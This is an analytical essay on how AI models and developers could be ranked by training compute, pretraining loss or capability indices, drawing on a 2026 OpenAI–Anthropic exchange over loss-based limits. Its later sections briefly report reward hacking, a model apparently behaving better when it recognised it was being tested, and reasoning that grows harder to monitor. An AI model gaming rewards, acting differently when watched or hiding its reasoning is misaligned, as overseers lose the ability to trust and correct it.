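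False figures are a separate problem, and Columbia University is the best-known example. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a Columbia mathematics professor, challenged the data behind its joint second place in the *U.S. News* ranking of national universities. Columbia had reported that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated the share at between 63% and 67% from the university's online class directory. In September Columbia admitted errors and published a figure of 57%, and *U.S. News* placed it 18th.

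One professor could expose the error because Columbia's class directory was public. *U.S. News* had printed the figure without a similar check. An AI developer's records of its computing jobs are private, so an outsider who doubted a compute total would usually have nothing to compare it with.

Schools can also refuse to supply data. Yale and Harvard announced in November 2022 that their law schools would stop doing so, and others followed. *U.S. News* kept ranking them, using figures that law schools must publish for their accreditor. Compilers of a compute table have no equivalent public source, because the figures that developers must report go to officials in confidence.

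### A ranking that drew out information

Rankings can also make organisations do useful things they would otherwise put off. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Nine questions in the latest edition concern computing, including the number of operations used in the final training run and, separately, the total including experiments.

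The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 questions. Several disclosed for the first time how many operations they had used to train their leading model. Some also set up internal procedures for answering the index. Part of the rise came from the new method, but the companies did disclose new information that readers could use.

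The average fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. The team had rewritten many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But individual companies' scores also fell. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

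Training compute is again one of the subjects companies disclose least about. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no total in 2025, although its overall score of 66 was one of the three highest.

The companies that disclose the most are not the ones at the top of a compute table. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. The index reports that companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, labour and computing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one. xAI, which has the largest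 training run known to Epoch AI, tied for last with 14.

The easiest way to gain a point in this index is to publish the information, so it is hard to improve a score without doing something useful. In a league table of training compute, however, an organisation can move up without publishing a more useful figure.

### Which conditions a compute table would share

Four conditions recur in these cases: participants supply their own figures, they choose what to enter, they benefit a lot from ranking high, and nobody checks their submissions. The table shows how far each ranking met these conditions.

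| Ranking | Source of the figures | Choice over what to enter | Stakes | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, early 2025 | Visitors' votes | Wide: many private variants, one public score | High | Weak: private results stayed private |
| *U.S. News* | Mostly the schools | Some, through gaps in the formula | High | Weak until outsiders looked |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Company reports, or the team's own research | Little: the team scores companies that don't take part | Modest | The team reviews each answer |
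| A compute table based on developers' figures | Developers | Wide: which models, stages and dates | Low now, higher if investors or regulators rely on it | None unless the compiler arranges them |

A developer can game a ranking without reporting its own score. Meta's Arena score came from strangers' votes, but choosing which variant to publish was enough to game it. A developer could similarly calculate its training compute under several counting rules and announce the most flattering total. Owners also decide whether to enter their computers in the Top500, but everyone who enters has to run the same test.

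A compute table has some protection against gaming that the Arena lacked. Training with more compute is expensive, at around $140 million for 10^26 FLOP by the estimate given earlier, and few companies would spend that for a better place in a table. Changing which operations to count costs almost nothing, so companies would probably start there, and a fixed counting rule and an audit can catch much of this. These safeguards would do less about the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, in which managers who care about an accurate figure neglect everything it leaves out.

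A compute table would also put less pressure on developers to disclose than the Transparency Index, which gives no points for information a developer withholds. The table can't enter zero for a developer that won't answer, because the developer has used some compute. Very large and very small totals can both make a company look good, so companies with totals in between have the least reason to publish them.

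## How well a compute rank predicts what a model can do

Even if every developer published an exact, audited total under the same counting rule and nobody tried to game the table, a reader could not be sure that the model in third place was better than the one in tenth. It probably would be if both developers had used the same methods in the same year, but methods differ between companies and a table covers several years.

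### The case for compute

Compute predicts performance best among models that share a training recipe, meaning the same methods and data. For such models, multiplying compute by a fixed amount improves performance by a fairly predictable amount, a regularity known as a *scaling law*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They modelled the link to compute as

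capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated an average k of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also found that capability scores track the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take over them. By their conversion, 0.39 units corresponds to tasks about four times as long.

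Growth in compute also explains a good part of the progress over time. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year. At the average k, the 4.4-fold yearly growth in training compute would account for 0.25 of that, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, guesses that algorithms contribute more, perhaps 60–80% of the progress, and that compute and data contribute the rest.

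In a rough test, compute rank predicts capability rank fairly well. At least eight prominent models released between March 2023 and July 2025 have both a compute estimate from Epoch AI and a capability score from Ho and colleagues: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Among these eight, the rank correlation between compute and capability is 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

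However, sorting the same eight models by release date gives a correlation of 0.98. Without GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, the correlations are 0.89 for compute and 0.94 for date. The sample is too small to prove that date is the better predictor, but date does at least as well here, and anyone can look it up. Compute may appear to predict capability largely because newer models tend to be both larger and better designed.

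Compute predicts cost, and therefore who can compete, more reliably than it predicts capability. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million, and a company that can't raise that much can't train a model on that scale, however good its methods are. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes AI development as starting with building a large computer. CNAS, an American think tank, warned in an older projection that rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier, but it also projected that the cost of training a model to any given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. The top of a compute table therefore gives a fair idea of who can afford the largest runs today, but not of how long their lead will last.

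### Better algorithms and effective compute

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They divide the yearly improvement in recipes among frontier models (0.297 units) by k (0.168), and raising e to that power gives about 6. A result that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months.

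Compute ranks across years are misleading unless adjusted for improvements in training recipes. *Effective compute* makes this adjustment by multiplying the operations a developer used by the efficiency of its recipe relative to a reference recipe. If recipes become six times as efficient in a year, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP this year has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP relative to last year's recipe. It would rank below a model trained last year with 10^26 FLOP by actual compute, but above it by effective compute.

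The size of the adjustment is very uncertain. The table applies several of the rates that Ho and colleagues report to a result that took 10^26 FLOP and a model trained a year later with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP for the same result a year later | Two years later | Effective compute of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of their range) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
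| 4-fold (from Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 20-fold (from Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 50-fold (top of their range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^27 |

The range is wide mainly because k is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, with four models in each. Llama 3.1 showed a much smaller return on compute than its predecessors, for reasons they couldn't identify. A smaller return means that algorithms must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. If it improves faster for large runs, a single multiplier would be wrong for much of the table.

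A yearly average also can't improve the ranking of models from the same year, because it multiplies all their figures by the same amount. Improving that ranking would require a separate multiplier for each developer. A developer can measure its own by training with its old and new recipes and comparing the results, but outsiders can't, and developers keep this kind of information secret.

Outsiders could instead infer a model's effective compute from its capability score by solving the formula above for compute. That would only restate the score in FLOP, and models would rank in the same order as by score, because a higher score always converts into more effective compute.

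Effective compute also depends on the choice of performance measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains that earlier research often used a model's error in predicting text, which misses improvements in post-training. For its own survey of forecasters, METR instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of two models. That is reasonable for a forecasting question, but someone compiling a league table has no such panel to consult.

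Compute still matters when algorithms improve. In the discussion backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guessed that methods introduced in 2026 had roughly tripled effective compute. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he supposes, a developer with the new methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. By the central estimate, a developer with three times its rival's compute has an advantage equivalent to about seven months of algorithmic progress.

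### Post-training and the case of GPT-5

Some operations also improve a model much more than others. The clearest example is the step from GPT-4o to o1, described earlier. It probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high, the version set to reason for longest, scored 95%, according to Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind.

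On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-high scores 0.51 units above GPT-4o. At the average k, 10% more pretraining would have added about 0.016 units. Gaining 0.51 units from more pretraining alone would have taken about 21 times GPT-4o's compute, or roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A league table that added the two training stages together would show an increase in compute of less than 10%.

This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't published the compute for o1's extra training or confirmed that it built the model on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered, which uses compute that training totals don't include. The gain from reasoning training also depends on the strength of the pretrained model, so the same training might have improved a weaker one much less.

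Similar methods helped OpenAI release a better model with a smaller training run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but Ho and colleagues score it 0.56 units higher. By their formula, achieving that improvement through scale alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-5 wasn't in the eight-model test because it has no compute estimate. Adding it just below GPT-4.5 in the compute ranking, the highest place consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, lowers the rank correlation for compute from 0.81 to 0.75 and leaves the correlation for release date at 0.98.

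GPT-5's smaller run may have reflected temporary conditions. Transformer reported that OpenAI was short of chips and under pressure to release a better model by the summer of 2025, and that reasoning training offered similar gains at a fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was only "waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch AI's researchers thought that post-training compute couldn't keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year. If the cheap gains from reasoning training run out, and pretraining and post-training bring similar returns, total compute could again become a better guide to what a model can do.

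Post-training seems to have made models improve faster as well as making them more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, as it did before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two separate trends best fitted three measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so the data can't separate the effects of the two.

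*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, cites research by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that training compute and the length of tasks that models could complete had both grown three- to fourfold a year. The essay points out that once reinforcement learning took off, task length grew faster even though spending on compute kept to its earlier trend. A forecaster who relied on the old relationship would have underestimated how fast task length grew.

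A model can also perform worse than its compute rank suggests. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that people didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI was behind on algorithms. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

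### Computation when the model is used

A compute table ranks a model by its training compute, but the model's abilities also depend on how much computation its user allows when it answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it does about 10^16, a hundred times as many. It may then solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, but its rank would not change.

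*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines this effect in AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Most tests limit how much computation an agent can use. Raising the limit changed the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. AISI had already suggested in March 2026 that modest limits made models look less capable at cyber tasks than they were.

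Tools can also make a model more capable without more training. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by connecting it to external tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also did considerably better with tools than without them. A regulator who cared about what people could do with a model would need to know what tools they had and how much computation they could use to run it, as well as the training total.

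Comparisons by capability have the same difficulty, because a benchmark score holds only for a particular set of tools and a particular limit on computation. This also weakens the case for ranking models by training compute.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the findings quoted by thezvi, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

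METR's conclusion is consistent with compute still mattering, because compute that grows at a steady rate can keep making a steady contribution to progress. Suppose that Ho and colleagues' industry-wide figures applied to Anthropic, with compute contributing 0.25 units of progress a year and algorithms 0.30. For total progress to be 1.9 times as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithms and everything else would have to contribute about 0.80 units a year, nearly three times as much as before. Compute's share of progress would fall from almost half to about a quarter.

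The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the finding about compute.

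METR's tentative estimate was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this share. He starts from a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI assistance doubles research labour but research compute (the chips used to test new ideas) stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand labour and compute together, and that accounting for this reduces AI assistance's share of the speed-up to less than half.

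His argument relies on an assumption about how Anthropic responded, since the company's research compute isn't public. But it is compatible with METR's finding, because a company can greatly expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster. A table of training runs would not show that expansion.

### Ranking developers by all their compute

Jared Kaplan suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, but that developer could still need many chips. According to 机器之心, he expects AI to keep making research more productive, but he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

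A ranking of developers by total compute would look very different from a ranking by largest training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, and describes these figures as more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

| Developer | Capacity available, in H100-equivalents | Main difficulty |
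|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Excludes chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, perhaps another 25% |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | Rents from several providers; similar exclusion |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Some smaller sites are poorly documented |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4–5 million | Google also uses chips for cloud customers and other products |
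| Meta's frontier laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Shares Meta's 2.3 million with systems that choose adverts and posts |

xAI has the largest training run known to Epoch AI, but it may well have had the least total compute of the five. OpenAI had more than twice as much. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, OpenAI's whole capacity could have done 10^26 operations in less than two days. A developer of that size can therefore choose from a wide range of run sizes, and the size it chooses says little about its resources.

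A league table can rank developers by the compute they own or the compute they use. Google would easily lead a ranking by ownership, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic would rank very low because they rent most of theirs. Ownership is relevant to who controls the supply of chips, but the compute each developer uses is a better measure of who can build and run AI models.

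Total compute is harder to define for Google and Meta than for the other companies, because the same chips can serve several parts of the business. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, but that division also serves Gemini models to business customers. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Any ranking of the two would depend on how whoever compiled it divided up Google's chips.

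The order can also change quickly. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5–6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2026, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI a year earlier. A single contract, under which Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI's total to Anthropic's.

A ranking of single training runs can help a regulator see which models are near a legal threshold, or help an investor estimate roughly what a model's final training run cost. A ranking by total compute better shows who could attempt a much larger run, test the most ideas or serve the most customers, but it is a poor guide to which company has the best model today, because a developer can use most of its chips to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that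 developers report how they allocate their compute. Combined with a total, that breakdown would show how much compute each company puts into research, which neither ranking shows.

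## Ranking by pretraining loss or a capability index instead

A league table could rank models by pretraining loss or a capability index instead of training compute. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text before post-training begins, and a capability index combines the finished model's results on many benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for both in November and December 2026, when they were arguing about which measure developers should use to decide when to slow down. Using either measure for a ranking would raise most of the same problems.

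### What pretraining loss measures

To measure loss, a developer takes *held-out* text, which it has kept out of the training data, and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on one token is the natural logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed. It is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a 50% chance and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. The average over N tokens is

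loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(probability of each actual token)

Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a way to get more out of each operation, even if total compute stays the same. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic thinks loss reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does, although he opposes relying on loss as a limit.

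### OpenAI's figures and proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's main models on held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. The newest models were below 0.8, including GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased model at 0.732.

Pachocki argued that new abilities had repeatedly appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results. Pachocki expects further surprises at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks loss will remain informative for longer than benchmarks, which models soon master.

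He proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

The history of OpenAI's models doesn't establish that lower loss caused each new ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models was improving over time. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. If a table listed two models at 0.76 and 0.73, a reader could tell which one predicted the test text better, but not what else it could do.

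Pachocki listed four weaknesses of pretraining loss as a shared measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. People don't care about predicting text for its own sake. Loss also doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, especially in reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

The gap between two models is hard to interpret because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. That removes 18% of the remaining avoidable loss if the minimum on this text is 0.6, but only 5% if the minimum is 0.2. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the first would be a much bigger advance.

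### Microsoft's entry, and why most losses can't be ranked

Microsoft soon supplied the first directly comparable figure from another developer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. The model uses the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) as OpenAI's models. Suleyman put it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is well behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

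A ranking on this test set measures how well models predict OpenAI's code. OpenAI's models may have an advantage if they trained on earlier code from the company with the same naming and layout conventions. Pachocki also warns that, because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

Most developers also use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer treats "uncomfortable" as a single token and another splits it into "un", "comfort" and "able". A model using the first tokenizer makes one hard prediction, while a model using the second makes a hard prediction followed by two fairly easy ones. The second model's average loss per token would be lower even if both models were equally good at predicting the whole word.

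The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte. The conversion is

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the loss into bits. The table applies the formula to two invented models tested on the same text.

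| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average length of a token | 4.0 bytes | 4.5 bytes |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.305 |
| Space needed to store 1 million bytes of the text | 41,000 bytes | 38,000 bytes |

Model A is ahead by loss per token, but Model B is ahead by bits per byte. The last row shows why the ranking by bits per byte is the right one. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and better predictions make the compressed text smaller. Suleyman suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte in future for this reason.

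Tokenizers can distort comparisons even between one developer's models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 and GPT-4o's was 0.904. If the new tokens were just 1% longer on average, the correction would be about 0.009, larger than the gap between the models.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses can't be used to rank their models against each other. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's newest unreleased model, but this doesn't make it the better predictor.

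### What a shared test set would require

Bits per byte would let developers with different tokenizers use the same test, but a fair test would need text that no developer had trained on. An independent body would have to commission the text or collect material written after the models' training data ended, and keep it secret. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's dataset was reasonable for a single comparison, and Suleyman called it a special case. In a recurring ranking, either company could choose training data that resembled the test.

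Keeping the test text secret is difficult because someone has to run the model on it. A developer that runs the model itself will see the text, and the independent body can't run it without the model's parameters, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A third party that both sides trusted could hold the text and the parameters. It would need the base model (the model after pretraining, before any post-training), because post-training changes the probabilities the model gives to ordinary text.

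The organisers would also have to choose the mix of prose, code and languages in the test text. A model trained mostly on code could have a lower loss than another model on software but a higher loss on novels, so the mix could decide which ranks higher. They would also need to fix how much earlier text each model is given, because a token on page 50 is easier to predict from the previous 49 pages than from one paragraph.

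The test would also have to be large. If losses on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million tokens would have a standard error of 0.002, which is as large as the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, which makes the error larger, but giving every model the same text removes some of the error from comparisons. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

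### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The table lists the published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, using figures reported by 机器之心. A higher index score is better.

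| Developer | Model | Loss, in the developer's own units | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
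| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss but are 15.5 points apart on the capability index. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137, and allowed o3, which scores 149. A league table sorted by loss would likewise rank GPT-4.5 above o3, and the three Claude Sonnet models would tie, although their index scores rise by more than ten points.

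Loss matches the capability index much more closely among Anthropic's more recent models. For the seven from Fable 5 onwards, the rank correlation between lower loss and a higher index score is 0.96, with only Opus 5.5 and the unreleased model from August out of order. For the five OpenAI models, the correlation is about 0.62. These samples are small, and newer models tend to do better on both measures. Still, the difference suggests that loss ranks models well only when they have had similar post-training.

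Kaplan's second objection applies Goodhart's law. A developer under a limit could make ordinary-looking technical choices that worsened its measured loss without weakening the finished model. It would sacrifice very little by doing so, because neither customers nor its own staff choose models by their loss. Making a model look weaker on a capability index is harder. The developer would have to release a worse product or falsify its results, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the falsification.

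In a league table, companies would want their loss to look low instead of high, so this distortion wouldn't help them. The obvious alternative is to train on text that resembles the test, which would be easy if the test were public. If the test were secret and varied, most ways of lowering the loss would also make the model a better predictor in general, so loss is probably a safer measure for a ranking than for a limit.

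His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a fault in any of them could have this effect.

As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models post-trained at about the same time. The audit's score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the base models grew stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He describes the result as preliminary. Of the four, Fable 5.2 also showed signs of knowing it was being tested most often, and it may have behaved better for that reason.

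The evidence is also thin because all four models come from one company and the comparison varies the strength of the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't directly test whether a small base model with a lot of reinforcement learning is more dangerous than a large one with little.

Kaplan also conceded OpenAI's point that as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported some decline in the readability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan expects that developers can compensate by using stronger models as monitors.

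He proposes using several measures together instead. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up its own development. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait for a period before using a new model to build its successor. This approach may suit safety policy, but it doesn't give a rule for ranking models in a table, because a model could rank first on one measure and fifth on another.

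### How to read the fall in loss during 2026

Two days after Pachocki's article, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

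OpenAI's unreleased model has to improve by another 0.032 to reach 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities to start appearing. That would take about two and a half months at the recent rate and almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

METR also found that capability scores hadn't accelerated nearly as much, according to 机器之心. Kaplan's figures show that the relationship between loss and index score is unstable. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.115 and the index score rose by 39 points. Between o3 and Astra, loss fell further, by 0.141, but the score rose by only 27 points because o3 had already gained a great deal from reinforcement learning.

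The sudden drop may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the first of the new models, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

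OpenAI's account is fairly close to gw's. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If they are right, the recent rate partly reflects catching up and is a poor basis for a forecast.

Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the change was much smaller. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, its loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. From then to the unreleased model of November, it fell about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The comparison is rough because it relies on only three models, but the difference from OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration supports the view that much of OpenAI's jump was specific to OpenAI.

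### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmark scores using *item response theory*, which examiners developed to compare candidates who had answered different questions. Companies test their models on different benchmarks, so a plain average would favor a model tested only on easy ones.

The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. It also gives each benchmark a slope, s, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

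score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software then searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 2 and difficulties of 1 and 2. A model with a capability of 1.5 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If it takes only the harder one and scores 27%, the formula still gives it a capability of 1.5. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations, explains that the method can therefore estimate a capability from any subset of the benchmarks. This works only if enough models have taken overlapping tests, because the overlap shows which benchmarks are harder.

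An index has to pass the same three tests as a compute figure. Its accuracy is worst at the top of the table, where models have nearly mastered the benchmarks. With a slope of 2, a rise in score from 50% to 51% adds 0.02 units of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.35, almost as much as Ho and colleagues attribute to a tenfold increase in compute. A few badly worded questions could produce a one-point difference, so an index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to separate the leading models.

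The size of a gap on the index also depends on the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different S-shaped curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another. The models would mostly stay in the same order, but a claim that progress had doubled in speed might no longer hold.

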